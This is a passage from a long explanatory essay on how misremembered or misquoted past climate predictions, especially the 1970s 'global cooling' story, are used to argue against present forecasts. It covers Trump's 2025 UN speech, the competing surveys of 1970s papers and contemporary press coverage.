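# How misreported past predictions affect trust in present forecasts: the case of climate science

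## What is the argument from failed predictions?

The argument from failed predictions is the claim that a new scientific forecast deserves little trust because experts' earlier forecasts were wrong. Climate science is a good field in which to study this argument because its forecasts go back more than half a century, many can be checked against thermometer records, and politicians still use the argument in prominent public settings.

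President Donald Trump made this argument in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025. *Trump called climate change a 'con job' at the United Nations* (Walling and Borenstein, 2025) counted the speech among his most expansive on climate. Trump said that in 1982 the head of the UN's environment programme predicted that climate change would cause a global catastrophe by 2000, as irreversible as a nuclear holocaust, and that in 1989 another UN official said global warming could wipe entire nations off the map within a decade. Before that, he said, "it used to be global cooling", which people in the 1920s and 1930s expected to "kill the world". He concluded that "all of these predictions made by the United Nations and many others" were wrong, and that "stupid people" had made them.

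These words and the dates he gave for global cooling, the 1920s and 1930s, are the same in CNN's rush transcript, *Trump Addresses World Leaders at U.N. General Assembly* (2025), and the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript (2025). The dates are odd because the world was getting warmer then, and the story usually places the cooling scare in the 1970s.

### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

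1. Somebody made a prediction.
2. The people who made it were experts of the kind who are making forecasts now.
3. The prediction failed.
4. Its failure shows that experts of this kind are unreliable.
5. So their present forecast deserves less belief than it would otherwise get.

Trump went through all five steps quickly in the speech. The predictions he cited are the statements from 1982 and 1989. "This is what they said at the United Nations" covers step 2, though it attributes one official's words to the whole institution. "Not happening" is step 3 and "stupid people" is step 4. His conclusion goes well beyond step 5. He called climate change "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", which wouldn't follow even if every step were sound. A forecaster's bad record is a reason to discount what he says, but not to believe the opposite, still less to think he is lying.

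Trump also used the same reasoning to support his own forecasts. He told the Assembly "I'm really good at predicting things" and "I've been right about everything", and on that basis he forecast that countries that stuck with green energy would fail. So he accepts that a source's track record, meaning all its forecasts that can now be checked, affects how much to believe its next one. Most people accept this too, for example when they choose between weather apps.

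Steps 1 to 3 are historical claims that anybody with access to an archive and a temperature record can check. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, which archives can't settle. A genuine prediction can fail badly and still give almost no indication of how reliable a forecast is when other people made it by other methods forty years later. The argument can therefore fail either because the remembered error never happened as described, or because it did happen but doesn't support the conclusion.

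The argument from failed predictions combines a historical claim, that scientists' past predictions failed, with an inference, that we should therefore distrust their present forecasts. People on both sides confuse the two. Showing that scientists never agreed on global cooling removes one reason to distrust climate forecasts, but a reason to trust them has to come from somewhere else, such as the physics or the record of forecasts that scientists really made. Someone who finds a badly wrong prediction in an old newspaper still has to explain why it should make us distrust present forecasts.

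### Where the history can go wrong

The global cooling example shows how little evidence a speaker needs to get an audience to accept steps 1 and 2. Trump attributed the prediction only to "they", without naming a scientist, paper or institution. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump Misleads on Climate Change and Renewables at U.N.*, scientists never broadly agreed that the Earth was cooling in the way they now agree that it is warming. One can find out what the research literature of the 1970s contained by counting papers, but "they said" doesn't tell a listener which papers to count.

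The wording of a prediction can also change within hours as people repeat it. On the day of the speech, Samaa TV's *Trump at UNGA calls for Gaza ceasefire, slams climate change as scam* (2025) carried a social media post summarizing the passage. Trump had quoted an official as saying that nations "could be wiped off the map", but the post read "they said whole nations would vanish in a decade". The post replaced a possibility with a definite forecast and one official with "they". The change also matters for step 3, because a forecast that something could happen is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast that it will.

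Step 3 can fail more simply, when the critic is wrong about what happened. Trump wrongly said in a speech that after the warnings of global warming "it started getting cooler". FactCheck.org pointed out that the four hottest years in NASA's record at the time of the speech were 2024, 2023, 2020 and 2016.

He also said that scientists switched to the phrase "climate change" when the warming didn't come, "because that way they can't miss". This seems to conflict with the rest of the passage, since a forecast that can't miss can't have failed. Read charitably, he was accusing scientists of quietly replacing a failed forecast with one that no outcome could contradict. That would be a serious charge if true, because a statement compatible with every outcome tells us nothing. But "climate change" didn't replace "global warming". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body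 that reviews climate research, has had "climate change" in its name since its founding in 1988, and FactCheck.org found "global warming" in more than 100,000 academic papers from the previous two years. "Global warming" refers to the long-term rise in surface temperature, while "climate change" also covers the changes that accompany it, such as higher seas and shifting rainfall. The forecasts that scientists make under either heading give a direction and a number of degrees, so they can turn out to be wrong.

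### Predictions, projections and scenarios

Much of the trouble with step 1 comes from treating all statements about the future alike. A prediction, or forecast, is a statement that something will happen by some time, or will happen with a stated probability, such as "There is a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow." A scenario is an assumed future course of emissions that researchers feed into a climate model. A projection is the resulting statement of what would happen if emissions and other drivers took that course.

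The IPCC says in *Annex I*, the glossary to the synthesis of its latest full report, that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". Loterre's *climate projection*, an entry in a French terminology database, repeats the panel's reason for distinguishing projections from predictions, which is that projections depend on assumptions about future society and technology "that may or may not be realized". The panel also uses "climate prediction" in a narrower, technical sense, which the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* lists alongside "climate projection". In this sense, a prediction is an attempt to estimate the climate's actual course over the coming seasons or decades from a particular starting state. It is usually expressed in probabilities because the outcome may be highly sensitive to that starting state.

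Even scientists don't always follow these rules. Bray and von Storch (2009), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, surveyed climate scientists and found that about 29% associated "projection" with probable developments and about 20% associated "prediction" with merely possible ones, both contrary to the official guidance. A letter in Physics Today's *No uncertain terms* defines a prediction as "an inference with certainty", like the date of an eclipse. That definition would exclude most of what the IPCC calls climate predictions and every weather forecast that gives a percentage. Because usage is this loose, the label on an old statement is weak evidence of what kind of claim it was, and readers have to check whether the statement itself was conditional.

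Some labels are misleading. Researchers long used "business as usual" for scenarios that assume no new policies and a continuation of recent trends, but to a non-specialist the phrase sounds like a forecast. The IPCC (2014) described its baseline scenarios, which assume no further climate policy, as "counterfactual constructions". They show how high emissions would go without such policy, so that readers can see what it would achieve.

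In an invented example, a team of modellers writes, "If emissions double over the next thirty years, the world will warm by 0.9 degrees." Emissions rise by only a quarter over that period, and the world warms by 0.5 degrees. A columnist then leaves out the "if" and writes that scientists predicted 0.9 degrees of warming and got barely more than half of it. But the team's figure applied only if emissions doubled, which they didn't, so the 0.5 degrees can't refute its statement.

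One might reasonably worry that nobody can ever show that modellers were wrong if every miss turns out to be a projection whose condition failed. The statistician William Briggs pressed this point in a conference abstract, *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast* (2014). In his account, a forecast concerns an observable quantity y and is conditional on a model M and a guess x about the future. If x doesn't come true, the forecast is void. But the model also implies a forecast for the conditions that did come about, and someone should work that out afterwards and compare it with what happened.

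This is right, so the proper way to score the invented case is to rerun the old model with emissions raised by a quarter. If it gives about 0.5 degrees, the modellers understood the climate well and the columnist was wrong. If it gives 0.8, the model overestimates warming and the columnist had a point, though not for the reason he gave. Calling a forecast a "projection" delays the test until actual emissions are known, but does not rule it out.

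Briggs goes further, arguing that forecasts, projections and scenarios are equivalent whenever people use them to look ahead. That seems too strong. A researcher who asks what would happen if emissions doubled hasn't claimed that they will. But if she presents the doubling as where the world is heading, she has made a prediction about emissions, and it is fair to judge her on it. So when we assess an old projection, we can ask separately whether the model responded correctly to its inputs and whether anyone said those inputs were likely.

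### What the forecasts are about

Most of the disputed forecasts concern global mean surface temperature, the average over all the planet's land and sea. Scientists usually report it as a difference from some earlier period. The IPCC commonly uses 1850–1900, the earliest period with reliable measurements over enough of the globe, and averages over 20 or 30 years to smooth out year-to-year variation. A cold winter in Chicago therefore doesn't test such a forecast. The baseline also matters when comparing an old projection with observations, because the amount of warming reported for a given year depends on the period it is compared with.

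Forcing causes most of the change in this temperature over decades. A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes or the sun. The Earth absorbs energy from sunlight and radiates heat to space. Greenhouse gases absorb part of the outgoing heat, so when their concentration rises, less energy leaves than arrives, and the surface warms until the two balance again. Carbon dioxide is the most important greenhouse gas that people add to the air.

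Aerosols are fine particles, most of which cool the climate by reflecting sunlight before it reaches the ground, although soot warms it. Burning coal produces both carbon dioxide and cooling particles, so researchers in the 1970s had reason to ask whether the warming or the cooling would be stronger. Particles in the lower atmosphere fall out within days, while carbon dioxide stays for more than a century and therefore builds up from year to year.

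A temperature projection can go wrong in two ways. The forcing may differ from what the scenario assumed, because people burned more or less coal than expected, cut air pollution, or a volcano erupted. Or the forcing may be about right but the model may simulate too much or too little warming in response, and only this second kind of error is a mistake about how the climate works.

### Who "the experts" are

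Step 2 needs a source that represents the field as a whole, but critics and campaigners alike tend to use whichever source is handy. A scientific paper reports one team's result, which the next paper may contradict. In an interview, a scientist gives a personal judgement, often on matters outside her own research, and a journalist decides which sentence to print. Editors write headlines to fit a small space and attract readers, and campaigners write slogans to get people to act. All of these can contain real predictions that fail, but none of them alone shows what the field believed.

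An assessment, a report written by a panel of scientists, comes closest to stating what a whole field knows. The best-known examples come from the IPCC, which two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up. The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists review the published literature, weigh papers that disagree, and state how confident they are in their conclusions. Other experts and governments then comment on the drafts. The process is slow and tends to leave out whatever only one group believes, which is a drawback if that group is right. But an assessment is much better evidence than a magazine cover of whether "the experts" predicted something.

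By this standard, neither of the UN statements in Trump's speech is a prediction by the field. Officials made both statements before the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. They may have been repeating what scientists had told them, but anyone who blames the scientists has to show that the claims came from them.

Anyone who claims that all of the UN's predictions were wrong has to account for the assessments, which are long and full of numbers. In reply to the speech, *Unpacking Trump's 'Con Job' Comments About Climate Change to the UN* (Doering and O'Neill) cites a study led from Tulane University, which found that the sea-level rise the IPCC projected in its 1995 assessment came within about a centimetre of the actual rise. This one success disproves the claim that every prediction was wrong, but no single success or failure can show whether the record as a whole is good.

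## What did climate scientists predict in the 1970s?

In the 1970s, a few serious climate researchers forecast cooling, more published work that pointed to warming, and many thought there was too little evidence to predict either. Climate scientists never agreed that the world was about to cool. In 1972 a well-informed person could have held any of these three views, but by 1979 hardly anybody still expected severe cooling.

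### Why the question was open

In 1963 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell published the first up-to-date global temperature record, using data from nearly 200 weather stations. It showed warming from the 1880s to about 1940 and then cooling, which scientists of the time usually put at 0.3°C. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) reports that by the early 1970s most researchers accepted the trend but did not understand it. Satellites then recorded growing snow and ice cover in the Northern Hemisphere, and the winters of 1972 and 1973 were unusually severe in Asia and parts of North America. In 1976 Damon and Kunen reported that the Southern Hemisphere had been warming.

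Meanwhile carbon dioxide, which Charles David Keeling had measured in Hawaii and Antarctica since 1957, was rising. In 1965 a panel advising President Johnson warned that emissions by 2000 might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate. Two years later the modellers Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 2°C. But the world was getting colder, which was the obvious objection. Even in 1981, Hansen wrote in *Climate impact of increasing CO2* that the major difficulty in accepting the theory was the absence of observed warming.

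Aerosols could explain the puzzle. They were increasing along with carbon dioxide, and enough of them could offset the warming it caused or even produce net cooling.

New dating of corals and ocean-floor sediments showed geologists that ice ages had been long and the warm periods between them short, often barely 10,000 years, and that small, regular changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing. The present warm period was already about that old. In 1976 James Hays and colleagues concluded that the trend over the next several thousand years was towards extensive ice in the Northern Hemisphere. They specified that this forecast ignored human effects such as the burning of fossil fuels, and that it described only slow trends tied to orbital cycles of 20,000 years and longer.

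People later merged three separate claims from this research into one. Scientists had observed a recent cooling, some thought aerosols might cause more of it, and many expected an ice age thousands of years in the future if humans did not affect the climate. None of these was a forecast that the world would be colder in 2000. Wallace Broecker, a geochemist who championed the orbital theory of ice ages in 1968, argued in his 1975 paper "Climatic Change: Are We on the Brink of a Pronounced Global Warming?" that we were.

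### Bryson's human volcano

The most prominent scientist to warn of cooling was Reid Bryson, a meteorologist at the University of Wisconsin. AIP's *Aerosols* (2026), part of Spencer Weart's history of climate science for the American Institute of Physics, traces his concern to a 1962 flight across India, when he found that dust hid the ground. He concluded that burning fields, overgrazed land and industry were producing enough haze to change the climate. At a symposium in Dallas in 1968, he showed a chart in which dust in the Caucasus rose with Russian economic output, and argued that human pollution could explain the cooling in Mitchell's record.

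By 1974 Bryson had an explanation of how a small cooling might have large effects. People emitted most of their aerosols in the northern middle latitudes, so the haze would change the temperature difference between the equator and the pole. He calculated that a change of a few tenths of a degree in that difference could shift the whole circulation of the atmosphere, including the monsoon that India depends on. He presented this explanation to journalists and to Congress, calling the source of the haze "the human volcano".

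Mitchell, on the same panel in Dallas, disagreed with Bryson. He calculated that a few volcanoes accounted for about two thirds of the Northern Hemisphere's cooling since 1940, though he allowed that human aerosols might cause substantial cooling in the next century. The argument that eventually counted most against Bryson was that aerosols leave the air much sooner than carbon dioxide. William Kellogg told a meteorological symposium in 1975 that warming from carbon dioxide must therefore eventually exceed cooling from aerosols. For aerosol cooling to match the warming, people would have to pollute more and more every year. The National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, from a 1977 report on energy and climate, made the same point about the limited threat from aerosols.

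Bryson never conceded, and in 1976 he and a colleague calculated that a slight fall in temperature was already under way. He was wrong about that, though his account of the past was more accurate. According to AIP, researchers in the 1990s, with much better data and models, found that industrial haze, helped by volcanoes, had held down Northern Hemisphere temperatures for a few decades in the middle of the century.

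### Rasool and Schneider's ice age

The calculation that critics cite most often appeared in *Science* in July 1971. In *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols*, Rasool and Schneider modelled the Earth as a single average column of air, divided into 60 layers and half covered by cloud. They worked out how much heat the column would lose to space, then looked for the surface temperature at which that loss balanced the incoming sunlight. They did this separately for added carbon dioxide and added aerosols.

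In Rasool and Schneider's model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 0.8°C, and even ten times as much warmed it by no more than 2.5°C. The gas already absorbed most of the radiation in its main band, so each further addition had less effect, whereas the effect of aerosols grew with each addition. Rasool and Schneider found that four times the estimated global haze of the time could cool the surface by up to 3.5°C. If that cooling lasted several years, they wrote, it could be enough "to trigger an ice age!"

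The factor of four was an assumption. Some studies suggested that the world's dust had doubled in 60 years, and one projection was that humanity's "potential to pollute" would grow six- to eightfold in the next 50. Rasool and Schneider wrote that if this growth raised the background haze fourfold, their calculation implied the cooling, and that such an increase "cannot be ruled out as a possibility within the next century". They added in their last sentence that nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by then. Their projection therefore depended on a scenario that they considered possible but hardly argued for.

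Rasool and Schneider's model was also wrong about carbon dioxide. It estimated that doubling the gas would cause 0.8°C of warming, well under half of Manabe and Wetherald's 2°C, and a note at the end of the paper put the figure at less than a third of their result. Rasool and Schneider gave three reasons for the gap, including lower absorption figures for carbon dioxide and an assumption that the whole lower atmosphere warms evenly. They thought the levelling-off of the warming curve mattered more than the number. But if the number is too low, the model makes it too easy for aerosol cooling to outweigh carbon dioxide warming.

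Other scientists found the flaws within a year. In 1975 Schneider and Clifford Mass checked an improved model against the effects of volcanic dust and found less cooling from aerosols and more warming from carbon dioxide. The new model predicted that "CO2 warming dominates the surface temperature patterns soon after 1980". Schneider had reversed his own result four years after publishing it. In 1978 James Hansen and colleagues simulated the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali. Their model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed, and they too concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence.

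### What panels of experts concluded

American institutions asked groups of experts about the future climate three times in five years.

The first answer came in the National Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Climatic Change* (1975), written by a panel that included Broecker, Manabe, Mitchell and the modeller Jule Charney. According to the introduction, "we do not know" how large future changes in climate will be, where they will happen or how fast. The preface describes a further concern, a "don't know" squared, meaning that officials might not know that scientists didn't know. The panel was less concerned about the advance of ice sheets, which takes thousands of years, than about lasting shifts of temperature and rainfall in farming regions. It called for a national research programme.

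The panel took the possibility of cooling seriously enough to ask for research funding and to discuss in an appendix the "likelihood of a major deterioration of global climate in the years ahead". Two later critics, Singer and Avery, exaggerated the panel's concern when they described the Academy's experts as having "hysterical fears" about a "finite possibility" of serious worldwide cooling.

In 1977, after a bitter winter in the eastern United States, the National Defense University sent a questionnaire to 28 experts, chosen partly for the diversity of their views. Twenty-four replied, and 19 of them answered the main question, which was how temperature between the equator and 80° north would change by 2000 compared with the late 1960s. Stewart and Glantz, in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985), set out the combined result:

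| Change by 2000 | Combined probability | Panelists in this category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.2°C colder | 10% | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.3°C colder | 25% | 3 |
| 0.05°C colder to 0.25°C warmer | 30% | 10 |
| 0.25 to 0.6°C warmer | 25% | 4 |
| 0.6 to 1.8°C warmer | 10% | 1 |

The probabilities look evenly balanced because the organisers chose the categories to make them so. The temperatures are the relevant evidence, and they lean slightly towards warming, with a middle value of roughly 0.1°C. Only four of the 19 fell in the cooling categories, which counts against a cooling consensus. There was no warming consensus either, since the group as a whole gave about a one-in-three chance of at least slight cooling.

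The survey was not very good either. Peterson and colleagues describe the respondents as eminent climatologists, but Stewart and Glantz say most had no training in climatology. They also criticise the organisers for using a single mailed questionnaire, which gave respondents no chance to compare answers and revise them, and for asking questions in a style that tends to make people overconfident.

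According to Climate Files, an online archive of documents, President Carter's executive office asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the science of carbon dioxide and climate. The panel that Jule Charney gathered at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979 gave a much clearer answer than had been available two years earlier. It reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the world by between 1.5 and 4.5°C. According to Peterson and colleagues, the report does not mention cooling, the threat of aerosols or a coming ice age. Verner Suomi wrote in its foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

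Suomi had also chaired the committee responsible for the 1975 report, and Charney had been on its panel. Within four years, some of the same people had gone from "we do not know" to a numerical range for warming. The 1979 report is probably the better source for the field's collective forecast from the 1970s, since the earlier Academy panel had declined to give one.

### The 2008 count

Peterson and colleagues tried to settle the question by counting papers. They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR (a large library of scholarly journals) for work published from 1965 through 1979. Their search terms included "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling". They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the science. They excluded conference proceedings but included a few prestigious reports.

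To qualify, a paper had to project climate change over decades to a century, or at least discuss something that influences climate on that timescale. The sorting rules were as follows:

- A paper counted as "warming" or "cooling" if it predicted, implied or supported a future change in that direction. An estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide therefore went under "warming", and an estimate of the cooling from human aerosols went under "cooling".
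- A paper counted as "neutral" if it projected no change, weighed both influences without saying which would win, or said that nobody knew enough to predict.
- Papers on things that nobody clearly expected, such as more volcanic eruptions or large fleets of supersonic aircraft, didn't count at all.

Peterson and colleagues found 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral and 44 warming. They also counted how often other scientists had cited each paper by the end of 1983, as a rough guide to influence. The cooling papers had 325 citations, the neutral ones 424 and the warming ones 2,043.

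Up to the end of 1971, the year-by-year list contains only ten papers, with five classed as warming, three as cooling and two as neutral. In 1971 itself, there are two cooling papers and no warming ones, so someone who remembers scientists talking about cooling that year may be remembering correctly. The lopsided total comes from 1972 onwards, when the list has 39 warming, 4 cooling and 18 neutral papers.

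Rasool and Schneider's paper received 144 of the 325 citations of the cooling papers, but some of those must come from scientists pointing out its mistakes.

The survey has weaknesses. Peterson and colleagues admit that their search was not fully reproducible because it involved following up references. They also sorted the papers themselves, and they were not neutral. When Fleck and Connolley announced the results on the blog RealClimate, they wrote that Connolley had spent years fighting the cooling story. But Peterson told Science News, in *Cooling climate 'consensus' of 1970s never was*, that the findings were "a surprise to us", because sceptics had repeated their version so often that the team had misremembered the period.

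A more serious problem is that many of the 44 warming papers aren't forecasts. The most cited paper on the list, Manabe and Wetherald's from 1967, calculates the effect of doubling carbon dioxide but doesn't weigh it against the effect of aerosols. Peterson and colleagues defend counting such papers on the ground that scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and aerosols were increasing. But if both are increasing, the direction of the temperature depends on which effect is bigger, and scientists disagreed about that. The same rule puts papers about aerosols alone in the cooling column, so it doesn't obviously favour one side. Still, the count of 44 to 7 is better read as a measure of where the research pointed than as a poll of what scientists expected. Even if half the warming papers were excluded and every cooling paper kept, warming would still lead by 22 to 7.

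### The critics' counts

Critics answered with longer lists of papers. *Massive Cover-up Exposed* (Richard, 2020), first posted in 2016 on the sceptical blog NoTricksZone, lists 285 papers from 1960 to 1989 that didn't share the supposed consensus on warming, 220 of them from 1965 to 1979. Richard gets an 83% consensus for "global cooling/weak CO2 influence" by comparing those 220 with the 44 warming papers in the 2008 survey and ignoring the neutral ones.

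Richard's largest group contains 156 papers on cooling since 1940 and forecasts of further cooling. The other 129 include 44 expressing doubt about human influence or arguing that carbon dioxide has a weak effect, 30 on uncertainties and the problems of models, 26 on other causes of climate change, and 10 on warmer periods in the past. A scientist could write most of those 129 papers without expecting the world to cool.

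Richard openly uses the wider rule and defends it. He says the cooling scare was primarily about the cooling that had already happened and the harm it was doing to harvests and weather, and that Peterson and colleagues excluded this by defining the scare as only about the future. This is quite a fair description of what worried people in 1974, but it doesn't support the argument from failed predictions, because a measurement of past cooling isn't a prediction.

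Kirtley (2018) checked Richard's list in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, written for Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics. He found three papers entered twice and no explanation of how Richard had searched. About a quarter of the papers in the 2008 survey reappear on Richard's list, all as evidence against warming, and Richard added no new warming papers. Kirtley also objects that Richard counted three decades as the 1970s. This objection is weaker because Richard gives a separate figure for the original fifteen years.

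In a second post, Kirtley looked at individual papers from Richard's 35 samples and from the longer list. One, on the movements of mammals since the last ice age, mentions that armadillos had retreated south from Kansas after some cold winters. Another describes a narrowing gap between daytime and night-time temperatures as a possible sign of a stronger greenhouse effect. The title of a third, by Hurd Willett in 1974, asks whether recent changes portend an imminent ice age, and Willett answers with "an emphatic NO". Richard had listed Willett for his view that carbon dioxide had little influence, and reported that view accurately. But Willett's rejection of an imminent ice age makes his paper weak evidence of a cooling scare.

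*The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth* (McFarlane, 2018) is a better piece of work. Angus McFarlane published it on the sceptical blog Watts Up With That six months after Kirtley's posts. He merged the two existing lists, kept only papers from 1965–1979 and dropped many of Richard's papers as irrelevant. He classed a paper as cooling if it expected cooling to continue or begin, warming if it expected warming to continue or begin, and neutral if it took no side. He moved 16 of Richard's "cooling" papers to neutral or warming, which weakened his own case. Of the 190 papers in his final list, he counted 86 as cooling, 58 as neutral and 46 as warming.

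McFarlane uses these figures to claim an "overwhelming scientific consensus" for cooling. He leaves out the neutral papers, which raises the cooling share from 45% to 65%, and May (2020), another critic, repeats the 65% as the share among papers "that offered an opinion". Nearly a third of the papers are neutral, and many of those address the question and say that the answer is unknown. They are evidence against an overwhelming consensus, so they shouldn't be left out as if they were about something else. McFarlane's own split by period also shows a shift away from cooling, which leads by 85% to 15% from 1968 to 1976 but trails by 48% to 52% from 1977 to 1979.

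McFarlane's result depends heavily on a list of papers that Richard had compiled to show that the consensus was for cooling. McFarlane also searched the journals himself but found only two papers to add. His extra search terms included "deterioration", "detrimental" and "severe", which Richard names as words that scientists of the period used for cooling. Compared with the 2008 survey, McFarlane's count of cooling papers rose from 7 to 86, while his count of warming papers rose from 44 to 46. A wider search that was fair to both sides should have found more of each. Kirtley had already objected that Richard's list was one-sided, and that objection applies to McFarlane's review too.

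Some of McFarlane's labels also look wrong by his own test. He moved a 1979 paper by Carl Sagan and colleagues from neutral to cooling, quoting their estimate that changes in land use might lower the temperature by 1°C by the end of the next century. But they wrote in the same sentence that this would "at least partially" compensate for warming from carbon dioxide, so they were describing something that would slow warming. He also counts Barrett (1978), in *Man and Climate*, as cooling, though Kirtley quotes Barrett's forecast that carbon dioxide should raise the temperature by 0.3°C by 2000 unless something such as aerosols offset it. He moved the Academy's 1975 report to cooling too, despite its statement that "we do not know". All 14 of the changes he lists to the 2008 survey's labels move papers away from warming.

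### The scientists who did forecast cooling

The critics are right that the 2008 survey missed some real forecasts of cooling. Kirtley concedes one, a 1972 paper in which the geologist George Kukla said that global temperature might drop by about 1°C in the next hundred years, though he called his extrapolation "somewhat speculative". McFarlane quotes another, unhedged forecast from the same year, by Kukla and Kukla, of "a long-lasting global cooling more severe than any experienced hitherto by civilized mankind".

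These omissions may not be random. McFarlane found 19 papers that Peterson and colleagues hadn't included in *Quaternary Research*, a journal for the study of the ice ages that isn't among the three archives they name. He classed 15 of them as cooling papers. Many papers about ice ages deal with thousands of years and would have failed the survey's timescale test anyway, but Kukla's timescale of a hundred years would have passed. The survey's count of seven cooling papers is therefore too low, though nobody has yet searched equally hard for cooling and warming papers to find out by how much. Fleck and Connolley also exaggerated when they wrote that scientists in the 1970s "were doing no such thing" as predicting a coming ice age.

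Richard also cites two pieces of evidence that don't depend on counting papers. According to a 1974 CIA report, Hubert Lamb, a leading British climatologist, had examined 27 forecasting methods and found that 22 predicted cooling for the rest of the century. The figure is striking, but it doesn't measure how good the methods were or how many scientists trusted them. Richard also quotes Stewart and Glantz, who wrote in 1985 that one could "effectively argue" that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was that the climate was moving towards a new ice age, and that by the late 1970s this view had seemingly reversed.

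Stewart and Glantz worked at a leading American atmospheric research centre and were writing only a decade after the event, so their impression deserves some weight. But they gave no count to support it, and their paper was about the design of questionnaires. Richard's other quotation supports him less. The statement that the causes of climate change "remain in dispute", which they supposedly acknowledged "as recently as 1985", comes from the 1978 report on the expert survey, which Stewart and Glantz were quoting to criticise it.

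Their paper also says that policymakers in Washington found the debate confusing because each side seemed to have good facts, and that this was partly the fault of scientists who drew attention only to information that supported their own views.

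## How did the cooling story spread?

The cooling story spread mainly through magazines. American journalists wrote a lot about global cooling in the 1970s, and from about 1990 critics of climate science quoted their articles as a record of what scientists had predicted. Most of the quotations are genuine, but the people who copied them often left out the dates and conditions, and one well-known magazine cover is a fake.

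### What the press printed at the time

Critics' favourite article is Newsweek's *The Cooling World*, a nine-paragraph piece on page 64 of the 28 April 1975 issue. Peter Gwynne, the magazine's science editor, wrote of "ominous signs" that weather patterns were changing and warned that food output could begin to drop "perhaps only 10 years from now". The headline presents cooling as a fact, but Gwynne wrote that the climate "seems to be cooling down". He added that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the trend but were "almost unanimous" that it would reduce farm output for the rest of the century.

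That is a forecast with a date, and it assumes that the cooling would last. But Gwynne attributed it to meteorologists in general. Peterson and colleagues, who published the 2008 count of scientific papers, also looked at the magazines and found that none of the four scientists Gwynne named had offered a projection. Three described cooling that had already happened, and the fourth discussed how sensitive farming was to the weather. Gwynne also quoted the National Academy of Sciences' admission that the basic scientific questions were "largely unanswered", but only after describing tornadoes and famines.

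Ten months earlier, Time's *Another Ice Age?* (1974) had reported three decades of cooling with "no indication of reversing" and suggested that odd weather "may be the harbinger of another ice age". The evidence included thick pack ice around Iceland and the southward retreat of the armadillo. The article gave only one timescale for an ice age, saying that if the sunlight reaching the ground fell by 1%, the planet could start sliding towards one "within only a few hundred years". It also mentioned a National Weather Service forecaster who thought the cooling might be temporary.

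In 1973, Science Digest ran the headline "Brace yourself for another Ice Age". But the article explained that "soon" could mean anything from two centuries to 2,000 years, and that the ice age would not come "within the lifetime of anyone now alive". It also mentioned that a little more carbon dioxide might warm the climate considerably.

Magazines gave different figures for how much the world had cooled. Time gave 2.7°F (1.5°C), five times the 0.3°C that scientists usually gave, though it called the number "at best an estimate". In "Climate change: Chilling possibilities" (1975), Science News put the fall in the Northern Hemisphere at 0.6°C. People who collect examples of cooling scares also like to cite that article, but it warned that scientists knew too little to extrapolate the trend and forecast that carbon dioxide would add half a degree by the end of the century.

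The New York Times published stories about both cooling and warming within three months in 1975. On 21 May it ran Walter Sullivan's "Scientists ask why world climate is changing; major cooling may be ahead", and on 14 August it ran his "Warming trend seen in climate; two articles counter view that cold period is due". The second headline gives critics of climate science some support, because a newspaper would not report that articles counter a view unless its readers were likely to have met that view already.

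Books were also split between cooling and warming. In *The Cooling* (1976), Lowell Ponte warned that cooling could kill billions of people by 2050, while *Hothouse Earth* (1975) described both polar ice caps melting. Reid Bryson, who expected cooling himself, wrote in his preface to Ponte's book that there were "very few pages" he could accept without questions about accuracy, precision or balance.

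Cooling got so much attention partly because of what Andrew Revkin, a New York Times science writer, calls "the tyranny of the news peg". A peg is the event that gives a reporter a reason to write a story, and editors prefer one that is new or dramatic. Carbon dioxide rises slightly every year, which is hard to present as news on any given day. A brutal winter is news, and it gives a reporter a reason to call a climatologist and ask about ice ages. In Time's *Forecast*, an article about a bitter winter, George Kukla told readers that frostbite and cars that wouldn't start were no reason to "start worrying about an Ice Age", even though he had himself forecast severe cooling.

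People who remember reading about global cooling in the 1970s are remembering real articles. El-Hai (2017), in an essay for Longreads, counts scores of them in outlets from Fortune to Popular Science. But these articles were journalism, and many contained qualifications that their headlines left out.

### The National Science Board quotation

One of the most useful quotations for critics came from a 1972 report by the National Science Board, the official body that governs the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research. Scientists prepared the long report, *Patterns and Perspectives in Environmental Science*, which included a paragraph on the future climate.

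James Schlesinger, who had been President Carter's energy secretary, quoted from this paragraph in the Washington Post on 7 July 2003. The Congressional Record (2003) reprints his article, and Peterson and colleagues give the original paragraph, so anyone can compare the two:

| The 1972 paragraph, in order | What Schlesinger did with it |
|---|---|
| To judge from past warm periods, "the present time of high temperatures should be drawing to an end" | Kept it |
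| "A long period of considerably colder temperatures" will follow | Replaced it with three dots |
| This will lead to the next glacial age | Kept it, but changed "to" into "into" |
| The glacial age is "some 20,000 years from now" | Ended the sentence before these words, without dots |
| It is "possible, or even likely" that people have already changed the environment enough to put the near future on "a different path" | Left it out |
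| Cleared forests, dust and industrial waste should have made the Earth reflect more sunlight | Left it out |
| More carbon dioxide should raise the temperature | Left it out |
| With natural factors added, scientists can estimate the effect "in terms of direction, not of amount" | Left it out |

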